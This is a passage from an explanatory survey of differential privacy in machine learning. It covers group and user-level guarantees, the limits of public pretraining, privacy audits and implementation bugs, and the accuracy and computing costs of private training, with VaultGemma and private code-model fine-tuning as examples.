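The group formula can also make the protection look weaker than it is, because it has to hold for every algorithm with the same ε and δ. Dong and colleagues showed that trade-off curves give a tighter result. Under Gaussian differential privacy, the μ for a group of k records is k times the μ for one record. The earlier run of 10,000 steps had an ε of 0.95 at δ = 10⁻⁵ and a μ of about 0.25. For seven records, the group formula gives an ε of 6.7, but its δ of 0.5% is far too large. Multiplying μ by seven instead gives an ε of about 9 at the original δ.

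*Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling* (Ganesh, 2024) calculates a group's guarantee directly from the number of its records in each batch. With Poisson subsampling, this number follows a binomial distribution, and in the worst case each record moves the noisy sum by C in the same direction. The older conversion can require a δ too small for the software to handle. In one example, Google's TensorFlow Privacy library returned an infinite ε for groups of nine or more records. *Optimal group privacy for dp-sgd* (Mahloujifar, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2025) also derives tight bounds for groups.

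### Protecting everything one person contributed

Suppose a patient has visited the hospital 40 times, and each visit is a separate record. If all 40 records are in one batch, his gradients, each clipped to length C, can together move the sum by as much as 40C. To protect his whole history rather than each visit, the hospital can combine his gradients and then clip the result to length C, so that all his visits together have no more influence than a single visit could. His records must stay in the same group throughout training. Ponomareva and colleagues warn that clipping random groups of k examples together doesn't provide privacy for groups of k, because one person's examples can end up in different groups.

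*Differential Privacy Regularization* (2024) describes how Charles and colleagues compared two ways to give language models a user-level guarantee. In example-level sampling, the developer clips each example's gradient separately and uses a special privacy accountant to calculate each user's guarantee. The developer must also limit how many examples each user contributes. In user-level sampling, the developer samples whole users and combines each user's gradients. With the same computing budget, user-level sampling tended to give stronger guarantees and better models, particularly when the privacy requirement was strict or that budget was large.

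User-level privacy is harder to achieve because each user has fewer others to hide among. If 1,000 patients made 10,000 visits, the hospital has only 1,000 records under a user-level guarantee.

### Secrets that many people repeat

Even a user-level guarantee covers each person only for the data they contribute, so information about them in other people's data is less protected. If 20 of Mr X's friends and relatives mention his diagnosis in their messages, and the model's guarantee is ε = 1 per user, then ε is 20 for the 20 people together. That allows their messages to raise the probability of an output by a factor of 485 million.

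Brown and colleagues argued in 2022 that this is a basic problem for language models. As Ponomareva and colleagues summarize the argument, it is hard to find a unit of text that matches what people consider private, partly because what counts as private depends on the context in which someone shared it. A company's plans can be secret even though 500 employees discuss them, while a harmless phrase may appear in only one person's messages. Differential privacy gives the phrase much stronger protection because it accounts only for how many records contain something.

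Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022) argue in *Position* that guarantees for single sentences are also insufficient unless the developer first removes or deduplicates every reference to a piece of sensitive information. Software can easily find exact copies, but 20 people who mention the same diagnosis will probably describe it differently. If the developer could find all their messages and treat them as one record, the guarantee would cover the diagnosis.

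### Public pretraining

Many private models start from a model already trained on public data without differential privacy. The developer then fine-tunes it, or continues its training, privately on a smaller, sensitive dataset. *Advancing Differential Privacy* (2023) reports that language models trained this way lose only a little accuracy. For images, pretraining on public data can greatly improve accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues cite a model trained privately from scratch on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, which reached 39% accuracy at ε = 8. Another model, pretrained on four billion images from the web, reached 86.8% at ε = 1, about the same as the best model trained on ImageNet alone without privacy.

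When only fine-tuning is differentially private, the guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of Peter W., a real person whose phone number GPT-2 memorized from a web document. Suppose a company fine-tunes GPT-2 on customers' messages with ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻¹², and advertises the result as privacy-preserving. The model may still complete "The phone number of Peter W. is" correctly, even though the guarantee holds. GPT-2's training data also included a long chat between people who probably didn't know it had been published.

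One reply is that the harm came from publishing the information, not from training on it. Tramèr and colleagues disagree, because a model can spread information far beyond where someone first posted it. They compare this to doxing, where someone gathers personal details that were already public but hard to find. Another reply is that developers can explain what the guarantee covers. Tramèr and colleagues doubt this would be enough, since people already find differential privacy hard to understand and often don't know which of their data is public.

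The strong results from privately fine-tuning pretrained models may not carry over to sensitive data. Every category in CIFAR-10, a common test set of small images, also appears in ImageNet, so a model pretrained on ImageNet has already learned to recognize them. OpenAI's CLIP scored 96.2% on CIFAR-10 without using any of its training images, so its ε for that dataset was zero. But another model trained on web data scored only 59.6% on a medical test without fine-tuning, barely better than guessing.

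Later evidence is more encouraging. Berrada and colleagues (2023) pretrained models on public images, fine-tuned them with differential privacy on medical data that included chest X-rays, and came close to the best non-private results. Tramèr and colleagues accept this as evidence that public pretraining can help in specialized fields, but note that the study covers only a few datasets and includes no comparison with private training from scratch.

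This answers part of their objection about usefulness, but not the one about Peter W. The guarantee covers the pretraining data only if the developer also pretrains privately, as Google did with VaultGemma, because private fine-tuning doesn't erase what the model memorized during pretraining. Otherwise, the developer can pretrain only on data that isn't sensitive or that people agreed to share for this purpose, or state clearly that the guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data.

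### Tokenizers, filters and packing

Before training, a tokenizer splits text into tokens, using a vocabulary that usually comes from counting common strings in a large collection of text. If that collection includes the private data, adding one document can change which string gets the last place in the vocabulary. Publishing the vocabulary then breaks the guarantee, because no noise hides that document's effect. VaultGemma uses a tokenizer that Google built without differential privacy for earlier models. Ponomareva and colleagues recommend using a tokenizer built from separate public data, or adding noise when building it and counting the privacy loss.

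Filtering doesn't weaken the guarantee if the software judges each document separately by a fixed rule, such as removing any page that contains a credit card number. Adding Mr X's document then changes the filtered data by at most one document. Rules that compare documents can weaken it. Suppose a filter deletes all copies of a text that appears more than 50 times, and Mr X's document is the 51st copy. Adding it removes the other 50 from the training data, so the guarantee has to cover a group of 50 documents. A filter that keeps one copy of each text avoids this, because one more document adds at most one distinct text.

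VaultGemma's developers also packed documents into sequences of equal length, so one sequence can contain several documents, and one document can span several sequences. If software joins all the documents end to end and cuts the text every 1,024 tokens, leaving out one document shifts every later cut. A guarantee for one finished sequence doesn't cover this change. Starting a new sequence for each document would prevent the shift but leave more empty space.

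### Training settings chosen with the private data

Developers usually try several learning rates, batch sizes and other settings, called hyperparameters. Choosing the model that scores best on the private records uses those records again. Papernot and Steinke (2022), cited by Ponomareva and colleagues, showed that with small models, hyperparameters can expose unusual records if the trial runs aren't private.

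Using default settings or tuning on similar public data adds no privacy loss. A developer who tunes on the private data can make every trial private and count them all toward the total ε. For 20 trials that each have an ε of 0.95 at δ = 10⁻⁵, as in the earlier run, basic composition gives a total ε of 19, but an accountant that treats them as one long run gives about 5. If the scores used to compare the models come from private records, the developer has to protect the scores too.

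Papernot and Steinke found a method with a smaller privacy loss when the developer releases only the best model. The developer draws the number of trials at random, then picks each trial's settings at random from a list. With a suitable distribution for the number of trials, the privacy loss grows logarithmically with the average number of trials. The proof doesn't cover the common practice of using earlier results to choose the next settings, but ordinary composition does.

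Some of the data's influence on the choice of training settings is almost impossible to include in ε. For example, an engineer who has worked with a dataset for years may pick good settings from experience. Ponomareva and colleagues consider private training of the final model the most important step. They ask developers to publish the guarantee for that training and, ideally, a second, weaker guarantee that also covers tuning.

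### Access, consent and legal anonymity

Differential privacy limits what people can learn from a model, but it doesn't restrict who sees the data during training. The hospital's staff or a cloud company may still be able to read Mr X's record. Tramèr and colleagues point out that private fine-tuning can make this exposure worse, because it works best with models too large to run on a phone. Users may therefore have to send their messages to a company's servers, whereas a smaller model could have run on their own devices.

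Ponomareva and colleagues also distinguish differential privacy from consent, transparency and data minimization (collecting and keeping no more data than necessary). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology takes a similar view in its *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2025), which describes a pyramid with ε and the privacy unit at the top, and security, access control and data collection further down. Each level depends on the ones below it, so a small ε is little help if someone steals the original records.

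European data protection law doesn't apply to anonymous information, but a differentially private model isn't automatically anonymous under it. In 2014 the EU's data protection authorities set out three tests for anonymization: whether someone can single out a person, link records about them, or infer information about them. They said differential privacy may remove these risks, depending on how it is used. The inference test could be hard to meet, because differential privacy allows conclusions like the one about smoking and cancer by design.

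The European Data Protection Board, which brings these authorities together, issued an opinion on AI models in December 2024. Under that opinion, a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data, or obtaining it through queries, is insignificant. Regulators must judge this case by case, considering every means someone is reasonably likely to use. The Board mentions differential privacy as a relevant safeguard but doesn't say what ε would be low enough.

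## How can a claimed guarantee be tested?

A claimed ε holds only if the training code does what the proof assumes. A developer who divides by the wrong number may add too little noise and still get a working model with a low reported ε. The model may even look unusually accurate because of the reduced noise. A privacy audit looks for such mistakes by attacking the training procedure. The guarantee limits how well any membership test can do, so a test that reliably exceeds that limit disproves the guarantee.

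### The steps of an audit

Jagielski and colleagues described how to audit DP-SGD in 2020 and proved that the result is a valid lower bound on ε. An audit works like this:

1. Choose a dataset D′ and an extra record that should be easy to detect, called a canary, such as a picture with the wrong label. Let D be D′ plus the canary.
2. Train many models on D and many on D′.
3. Run a membership test on each model. A simple test answers "in" if the model's loss on the canary is below a threshold, which the auditor has chosen using other models.
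4. Calculate the true and false positive rates, with a confidence interval for each.
5. Take the lowest plausible true positive rate and the highest plausible false positive rate, and calculate

ε ≥ ln((TPR_low − δ) / FPR_high).

The confidence intervals are essential. If a test output "in" for one model trained on D and for none trained on D′, the raw rates would give an infinite estimate of ε, but testing a few more models could change that estimate completely.

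The number of models also limits what an audit can show. Suppose a test is right about all 500 models trained on each dataset. At 99% confidence, the true positive rate is at least 98.9% and the false positive rate is at most 1.1%, so ε is at least 4.54. With this many models, the audit could not give a higher bound even for training with no privacy protection. To show that ε is at least 8, the auditor would need about 16,000 models per dataset and no wrong answers. Adding k copies of the canary makes it easier to detect, but the auditor must then divide the resulting bound on ε by k.

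An audit can refute a claimed ε but never prove one. Jagielski and colleagues compare audits to attempts to break a code, where failure doesn't rule out a cleverer attack. A low result may mean that training is private, or only that the auditor chose a poor canary or a weak test. For example, the standard attack described earlier found almost no leakage from training with clipping but no noise. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, used blank and mislabelled pictures as canaries on another dataset and got lower bounds on ε between 23 and 41, when the highest possible result with their 2,000 models was 44.

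### A claim of ε = 0.21 that was false

In 2022 Stevens and colleagues published Backpropagation Clipping, a variant of DP-SGD. Their code trained a model to recognise MNIST digits with 98.9% accuracy, and they claimed a guarantee of ε = 0.21 at δ = 10⁻⁵. This was far better than any earlier method had achieved.

Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues audited the code in *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022). Their canary was a mislabeled picture from the MNIST test set with a checkerboard drawn in one corner. They chose it from 25 candidates by training 1,000 models with each, and used another 2,000 models to choose the loss threshold. They discarded all these models so that their choices couldn't bias the result.

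They then trained 100,000 models with the canary and 100,000 without it. The test answered "in" for 4,922 of the models trained with the canary and 174 of those trained without it. The confidence intervals put the true positive rate above 4,491 in 100,000 and the false positive rate below 274 in 100,000. Therefore

ε ≥ ln((0.04491 − 0.00001) / 0.00274) > 2.79.

The chance that these intervals are wrong is below one in 10 billion. If the claim had been true, a false positive rate of 274 in 100,000 would have allowed a true positive rate of at most 339 in 100,000. Tramèr and colleagues note that 1,000 models, which would take about eight hours to train on one graphics processor, would have been enough to reject ε = 0.21 with 99% confidence.

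The cause was a mistake in calculating the sensitivity. Backpropagation Clipping clips each layer's input to length C₁ and the error signal that comes back through the layer to length C₂. One record can then change the layer's gradient by at most C₁C₂. But the code used a loss that averages over the batch, so each record's error signal was already divided by the batch size, |B|, before clipping. The code divided by |B| again when it calculated the sensitivity, and used C₁C₂/|B| instead of C₁C₂. With batches of 4,096 records, the noise was 4,096 times too small, so the true ε was probably much higher than 2.79. Stevens and colleagues accepted the finding and increased the noise.

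Tramèr and colleagues suggest a simple check that would have caught the mistake without an attack. If each record can change the batch's gradient g by at most s, then a batch of |B| records can't produce a gradient longer than |B| times s:

‖g‖ ≤ |B| · s.

In the audited code, C₁ was 1 and C₂ was 0.01, so s was 0.01/4,096 and no layer's gradient should have been longer than 0.01. The code failed this check. It passes with the correct sensitivity, but the extra noise makes the model much less accurate. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two other private training programs with very similar mistakes.

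### How close audits come to the proven ε

If the code is correct, an audit can still show how much the proof overstates the risk. Early audits of DP-SGD on ordinary datasets produced estimates of ε far below the proven value, which suggested that the proven value might be too high. Nasr and colleagues showed that for an attacker who sees every training step, most of the gap came from weak audits.

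The first change was to use a gradient as the canary instead of a record, with a value of C for one weight and zero for all the others. The second was to have the auditor look at the noisy sum for that weight at each step. Apart from any small contribution from the other records, this sum contains only noise if the canary is absent and noise plus C if it is present. Each step therefore gives a new measurement, and two training runs provide thousands of them.

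They also converted the error rates using the trade-off curve for Gaussian noise:

μ ≥ Φ⁻¹(1 − FPR_high) − Φ⁻¹(FNR_high),

where FNR_high is the highest plausible false negative rate. Suppose a test has a false positive rate of 23% and a true positive rate of 31%, and we ignore statistical uncertainty. The usual formula gives ε ≥ ln(0.31/0.23), or 0.3. The Gaussian formula gives μ = 0.24, which corresponds to an ε of about 0.9 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The usual formula wastes information because it has to allow for every kind of algorithm. The new ε is reliable only if the noise really is Gaussian, but error rates that break the claimed curve show that something is wrong in any case.

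With a proven ε of 8 on CIFAR-10, this method gave a lower bound of 7.09, or 5.80 with the stricter type of confidence interval used in the MNIST audit. When the attacker saw only the final model, the lower bound fell to about 1.6, even with 2,000 models.

In *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Annamalai and De Cristofaro got much closer using only the final model. The proof for DP-SGD holds for any starting weights, so an auditor can choose the worst ones. They first trained the network without privacy on similar data, so ordinary records had very small gradients during private training and the canary stood out. The table shows their results for a proven ε of 10, with 200 models per audit.

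| Dataset | Ordinary starting weights | Worst-case starting weights |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.41 | 6.48 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.69 | 4.96 |

On samples of 1,000 records, the worst-case results rose to 7.21 for MNIST and 6.95 for CIFAR-10. For a pretrained network in which private training changed only the last layer, an audit with 1,000 models gave 8.30. In practice, an attacker might be able to choose the starting weights, because many developers start from a model someone else published. But every training step in these experiments used the whole dataset, so the results don't measure how much random batches help when the attacker sees only the final model.

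### Audits that need only one training run

Training even two copies of a large model can take too much compute. In 2023, Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski proposed using thousands of canaries in a single run. The auditor includes or omits each canary at random, trains once, and then guesses which ones were included, so each canary serves as a separate experiment.

Earlier one-run methods reduce each canary's result to a guess of "in" or "out". *Let's Ask Gauss* (Agrawal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) keeps the full measurement. Its method sums a canary's measurements over all T steps and divides by √T to get a score. In the paper's CIFAR-10 experiment, T was 2,500, q was 0.0819, C was 1 and σ was 2.62. Without the canary, the score follows a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 2.62. With the canary, the centre moves to √2500 × 0.0819, or about 4.1, a shift of about 1.56 standard deviations.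 The auditor estimates both curves from the scores of 5,000 canaries and reports the lowest ε consistent with them at 95% confidence. The canaries reduced the model's accuracy by about one percentage point.

Agrawal and colleagues also planted three mistakes in the code, each of which raised the true ε above the claimed 8. The table compares their method with the original 2023 method and a 2025 method by Mahloujifar, Melis and Chaudhuri.

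| Code | True ε | 2023 method | 2025 method | 2026 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8.00 | 3.33 | 4.70 | 6.65 |
| Noise set for half the real clipping threshold | 21.98 | 5.54 | 9.40 | 15.84 |
| Twice as many steps as planned | 12.12 | 4.32 | 6.65 | 9.78 |
| Twice the planned sampling rate | 18.88 | 5.53 | 9.37 | 16.16 |

An audit reveals a mistake only if its result is above 8. The 2023 method misses all three, the 2025 method finds two, and the 2026 method finds all three. A looser audit can therefore pass code whose true ε is more than twice the claimed value.

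The 2026 method assumes that the scores follow bell curves and that the auditor sees every step. One-run audits that use only the final model are much weaker. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) used a computer search to find effective canary images. At a proven ε of 8, these gave an average lower bound of only about 0.4, while random canaries gave between 0.1 and 0.15. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) found that results varied greatly from run to run, and that at ε = 1 every type of canary gave a lower bound close to zero.

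### Auditing language models

For a language model, the canary is a piece of text. Random tokens are easy to recognise but can be hard for a model to learn during light fine-tuning, while ordinary sentences may not stand out. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) had a language model write the canaries at a high temperature, which makes it choose unlikely words more often. The resulting canaries look like odd emails and contain no private data, so the auditor can read them freely and repeat them in the training data to measure the risk for repeated secrets.

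The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, on emails from the energy company Enron. They included 3,000 canaries in the training data and left out another 3,000 for comparison. They scored each canary by how much more likely fine-tuning had made its text, then estimated μ from how well the scores separated the two groups. The highest μ this setup can show is 7.17, which requires perfect separation.

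In the main experiments, the model was trained without differential privacy, and μ measured how much it had memorized. In smaller experiments with DP-SGD, the new canaries still revealed leakage when every older type gave a μ below 1.35, so an auditor using only the older types would have seen little sign of a problem.

Some developers keep their private model secret and release only synthetic text it generates. To audit such a release, Mitchell and colleagues fine-tuned a second model on 100,000 synthetic emails and tested whether it favoured the canaries from the first model's training data. It often did, and it could complete some of them, though the synthetic emails leaked much less than the first model. This audit detected far more leakage than an earlier one that counted pairs of neighbouring words. Mitchell and colleagues stress that low measured leakage is necessary but often not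 sufficient to consider a model private, and they recommend also using DP-SGD.

### Comparing a program's internal values

Even a successful audit shows that something is wrong but not where. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that examines the program's internal steps. The tool runs the program once on D and records every call to a function that adds noise, including the input, the declared sensitivity and the output. It then runs the program on D′ with the same random numbers, but has each noise function return the output recorded in the first run.

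Reusing the outputs gives later parts of the program the same noisy results in both runs. The tool can then check that the inputs to each noise function differ by no more than the declared sensitivity, and that everything that should not depend on the private data, such as the amount of noise and the order of the calls, is identical. *Privacy in theory, bugs in practice*, a blog post about the study by Erb and Fitzsimons, gives the example of a program that counts records, doubles the count and adds noise for a sensitivity of 1. The input to the noise function is 6 with three records and 8 with four. This difference of 2 exceeds the declared sensitivity, so two runs are enough to expose the mistake.

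Cebere and colleagues report 13 violations from an audit of 12 open-source libraries. One bug they describe, in SmartNoise SQL, made the reported ε too high, which does not harm privacy. They found no problems in several other libraries, including JAX Privacy and TensorFlow Privacy, which many developers use for DP-SGD.

Several of the violations affect model training:

- **Linear regression in Diffprivlib.** The sensitivity depends on the largest value a feature can have, but the code used the lower limit twice and ignored the upper one. For a severity score between 0 and 10, part of the calculation should have had a sensitivity of 10², or 100. The code gave 0, so it added no noise there.
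- **Logistic regression in Diffprivlib.** The code took the list of possible labels from the private data. If Mr X is the only patient with a rare disease, the model has a label for that disease only if his record was included.
- **Covariance in SmartNoise, which its logistic regression uses.** The code clipped the data and saved the result, then did the calculation with the original, unclipped data. One extreme record could therefore have an almost unlimited effect.
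- **DP-SGD in Opacus.** The code calculated the divisor from the secret size of the dataset, the problem described earlier. Someone had reported it more than two years before.

Many libraries also mishandled infinite values and NaN ("not a number"), the result of calculations such as zero divided by zero. Checking whether NaN is above a limit always returns false, so a program that clips only values above the limit leaves NaN unchanged. Adding noise to NaN still gives NaN, so one record containing it can turn the whole output into NaN and reveal that the record was in the data. Opacus was among the libraries with this problem.

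This kind of test covers only the pairs of datasets that the developer tries, so it can miss a mistake that only an unusual record would trigger. It also requires control over the program's random numbers, and in its basic form it assumes that the noise functions are correct. If the developer doesn't trust a noise function, the tool can run it many times on the two recorded inputs and estimate its privacy loss, which takes far fewer samples than auditing the whole program. Erb and Fitzsimons say that several of the libraries have agreed to run these checks routinely.

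### Noise that is correct only on paper

A noise function can follow the right formula and still leak information because computers round numbers. The proofs assume noise with infinitely many digits, but a computer usually stores a number in 64 bits, which leaves small gaps between the numbers it can represent. The gaps are 2⁻⁵² wide between 1 and 2, and half as wide between 0.5 and 1. In 2012 Ilya Mironov showed that simple programs for Laplace noise cannot produce certain outputs, and that the missing outputs depend on the secret value.

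In *Tiny bits matter*, Desfontaines describes a related problem. Suppose a hospital adds noise to a count that is either 0 or 1. If the count is 1, the result is always a multiple of 2⁻⁵³. Noise of 0.5 or more in either direction is already such a multiple, and smaller noise gives a result between 0.5 and 1.5, where the computer can't represent anything finer. If the count is 0, the result is the noise itself, which can have finer digits when it is close to zero. Anyone who sees a result that isn't a multiple of 2⁻⁵³ knows that the count was 0.

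If the noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 and uses all the digits available, this happens about a quarter of the time when the count is 0 and never when the count is 1, so δ would have to be at least about 0.25, however large ε is. Desfontaines found the problem in three open-source libraries, all of which already included measures against rounding attacks.

Jin, McMurtry and colleagues (2021) showed in *Are We There Yet?* that rounding can also break DP-SGD. Their attacker sees the noisy gradients, as a server does in federated learning, and knows the other records. The attacker subtracts the known gradients, once with Mr X's gradient and once without it, to get two candidates for the noise, then checks which one the computer's noise function could have produced. Some common functions make two noise values from the same pair of random numbers, so the noise on one weight helps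 to check the noise on the next. The attack worked on the noise functions in NumPy and PyTorch, two widely used software packages, and identified whether a record was in a batch up to 92.56% of the time. The developers of Opacus proposed a fix after learning of the attack.

One defence is to draw the noise from whole numbers, which avoids rounding. But Jin and colleagues found that two programs that do this took longer to produce larger noise. An attacker could time them to estimate the noise, then subtract it. This revealed the secret value in up to 99.65% of attempts on a private sum.

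Ordinary audits are unlikely to detect either problem because they measure the model's loss or the approximate size of a noisy gradient, and noise with missing values still follows the expected bell curve. To find these problems, an auditor has to examine the last digits of the output or measure how long the program takes.

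## What do clipping and noise cost in accuracy and computing?

Even when the code is correct, clipping and noise make a model less accurate. Training also takes more computing, because the software has to calculate each record's gradient separately and a big model needs very large batches to reduce the effect of the noise.

### Noise in every weight

Each step adds a separate draw of noise to every weight, so the length of the noise vector grows with the square root of the number of weights. With σ = 1 and C = 1, that length is about 1,000 for a model with a million weights and about 32,000 for one with a billion. The sum of 1,000 clipped gradients has a length of at most 1,000, which it reaches only if they all point the same way. In the billion-weight model, the noise would therefore be at least about 32 times as long as the sum of the gradients.

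Large models tolerate noise better than you would expect from these lengths. Abadi and colleagues found that a bigger hidden layer didn't make their digit classifier less accurate, possibly because much of the noise points in directions that hardly affect the model's predictions. To balance noise against clipping bias, they suggest setting C to the median length of the unclipped gradients, although measuring that median uses the private data again.

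### The noise-batch ratio

A larger batch reduces the noise in the average gradient without adding bias. With C = 1, the noise in each entry has a standard deviation of σ/B, where B is the batch size. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calls this the noise-batch ratio. It is a better guide than σ to how well a model will learn.

Doubling the batch halves the ratio if σ stays the same. But each record then enters twice as many batches, so σ has to rise to keep ε the same. The table shows the effect for a million records and the earlier run of 10,000 steps, with ε held at about 0.95.

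| Batch size | σ needed | Noise-batch ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 1.20 | 4.81 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 5,000 | 2.09 | 4.18 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10,000 | 4.00 | 4.00 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 20,000 | 7.91 | 3.95 × 10⁻⁴ |

Doubling the batch from 2,500 to 5,000 reduces the ratio by 13%, but doubling it from 10,000 to 20,000 reduces the ratio by only 1%, for twice the computing. Larger batches stop helping at roughly N√(ε/T), where N is the number of records and T is the number of steps. That is about 10,000 here. For VaultGemma it is over 50 million, about 100 times the batch its developers used. Doubling VaultGemma's batch would almost halve the ratio, because σ would only have to rise from 0.61 to about 0.66.

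### Memory and speed

Clipping requires the length of each example's gradient, while ordinary training requires only the sum of the gradients. In a model with a billion weights, one gradient takes 4 gigabytes at the usual 32 bits per number, so storing 1,000 of them would take 4 terabytes. In 2016, private training on small photographs took Abadi and colleagues 180 seconds per pass through the data, compared with 40 seconds for ordinary training.

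A technique called ghost clipping finds the length of each example's gradient without storing the gradient. Suppose a layer has 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs. Its gradient on one token is a grid of a million numbers, each an input multiplied by an error signal. The length of the grid is the length of the inputs multiplied by the length of the error signals, so the software can calculate it from 2,000 numbers. For longer text, it has to compare every pair of tokens. The software then computes the gradients again to add them up with the right scaling, which takes extra time.

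*FlashDP* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) avoids most of this extra work by computing, measuring and clipping the gradients in the graphics processor's fastest memory. The table compares methods on GPT-2 large, with two sequences processed at a time.

| Method | Memory | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 39 GB | 6,800 |
| Opacus, storing every gradient | 48 GB | 3,800 |
| Ghost clipping | 35 GB | 3,800 |
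| FlashDP | 39 GB | 5,900 |

Opacus ran out of memory on an 80 GB processor when processing four sequences at a time. FlashDP reached 90% of the speed of ordinary training on Llama 13B. But it clips each layer separately, so the privacy accounting has to cover a noisy release from every layer. These speeds also leave out the larger source of extra computation, which is that private training has to process far more records.

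### Image classifiers since 2016

Abadi and colleagues' classifier for handwritten digits reached 97% accuracy at ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵, compared with 98.3% without privacy. At ε = 0.5 it reached 90%. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of small colour photographs, accuracy was 73% at ε = 8 and 67% at ε = 2, compared with 80% without privacy. The CIFAR-10 results depended on first layers taken from a model trained on CIFAR-100, a similar collection that the researchers treated as public.

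Much of the later progress has also relied on public data. In the ImageNet results described earlier, the model pretrained on web images had a much smaller ε and was still more than twice as accurate as the one trained privately from scratch. Training a good image classifier on private pictures alone is still much harder than fine-tuning one that was pretrained on public data.

### Scaling laws for private training

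Developers of language models use scaling laws to decide how to divide computing between a bigger model and more training. The usual laws don't work for private training. To find laws that do, McKenna and colleagues trained BERT models, which fill in missing words, with 4.5 million to 778 million weights. They tried 18 levels of noise and recorded the loss throughout training. From these results, they could predict the loss for any combination of model size, number of steps and noise-batch ratio. A privacy accountant computes the ratio for a chosen ε, dataset and batch size, so a developer can compare thousands of plans without training any of them.

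The best private models are much smaller than ordinary ones. With 100 million records and 10²² arithmetic operations, the best size is about 100 million weights, compared with 10 billion without privacy. A common rule for ordinary training is 20 tokens per weight, but private training with ε between 1 and 10 usually works best with 1,000 to 100,000 tokens per weight.

Extra computing also eventually stops helping much. With 100 million records and ε = 1, the loss barely improves beyond about 10²⁰ operations, at which point the best model has 114 million weights. Reducing the loss much further requires more people's data or a larger ε. McKenna and colleagues estimated that a private model with a billion weights would need data from a billion people, an ε of about 10 and 10²³ operations.

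The experiments always used batches of 1,024 records and simulated larger ones by reducing the noise. The researchers acknowledge that this may underestimate the benefit of large batches.

### VaultGemma

Google released VaultGemma, a model with a billion weights, in September 2025. All of its pretraining was differentially private, under the guarantee described earlier (ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens). Training took 100,000 steps with σ = 0.614 and an expected batch of 517,989 sequences, so the noise-batch ratio was about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶.

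The developers chose short sequences to reduce computing, which allowed larger batches. Each of 2,048 chips processed four sequences at a time and repeated this 64 times before every update. They also refined the scaling laws by fitting a curve to seven learning rates for each setting, and the final loss was within 1% of their prediction.

VaultGemma processed about 53 trillion tokens in training, or 53,000 per weight, which took roughly 3 × 10²³ operations. The same computing could have trained an ordinary model with about 50 billion weights under the 20-token rule. Developers often train small models on more tokens than that rule suggests, since small models take less computing to run, but the difference is still very large.

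The guarantee's δ is also too large. It should be far below one divided by the number of records, but it is roughly equal to that, since the dataset's 13 trillion tokens would fill about 13 billion sequences. The protection from Gaussian noise weakens gradually, so this doesn't mean that training exposes a whole record, but ε would be higher at a smaller, safer δ.

*VaultGemma* compares the model with Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary Google model of the same size, and with the 1.5-billion-weight version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

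| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (easy science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | not given |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

VaultGemma's developers say that private training now gives results comparable to ordinary models from about five years earlier. This holds for the science questions, but VaultGemma scores well below GPT-2 on HellaSwag. The gap with Gemma 3 is largest on factual questions, which makes sense because a fact that appears in only a few sequences is hard to learn when each sequence has so little influence. Some of the gap comes from VaultGemma's use of Gemma 2's older design and training recipe.

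To test for memorization, the developers gave the model the first 50 tokens of about a million training samples and checked whether it produced the next 50. They counted exact matches and those that differed by up to 10%. Every ordinary Gemma model repeated some of its training text, while VaultGemma repeated none. However, Cooper and colleagues found that a model can memorize text that nobody manages to extract this way.

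VaultGemma still seems to be the largest open model with fully private pretraining. Google Research's list of *Security, Privacy and Abuse Prevention* posts shows no successor up to October 2026. In November, *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) still used VaultGemma as its example of a privately pretrained model.

### Private fine-tuning

Private fine-tuning loses much less accuracy and takes much less computing than private training from scratch, because the model has already been trained on the language and the developer can train a small number of added weights. LoRA, the most common way to do this, leaves the original weights unchanged. *JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes Google's software library, reports that the company has privately fine-tuned models with several billion weights on thousands of machines.

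In *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy*, Grigorenko, Stanojević and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune Mellum, a code-completion model with 4 billion weights, on private internal code from JetBrains, a maker of programming tools. Their ε was about 30. The table gives three measures of completion quality.

| Model | Overlap with the real code | Rating by a language model | Longest run of matching lines |
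|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 69.3 | 0.676 | 0.532 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 75.3 | 0.753 | 0.643 |
| Private fine-tuning | 74.8 | 0.730 | 0.613 |

The private model kept 92% of the improvement on the first measure and about 70% on the other two. Grigorenko and colleagues call the differences statistically insignificant, but the differences on the last two measures are several times the stated margins of error. Membership inference became much harder, and the attack's AUC fell from 0.901 to 0.606. But the private model was trained on 80,000 examples and the ordinary one on 8 million, so neither the accuracy comparison nor the attack comparison isolates the effect of clipping and noise. JetBrains used the model only for research.

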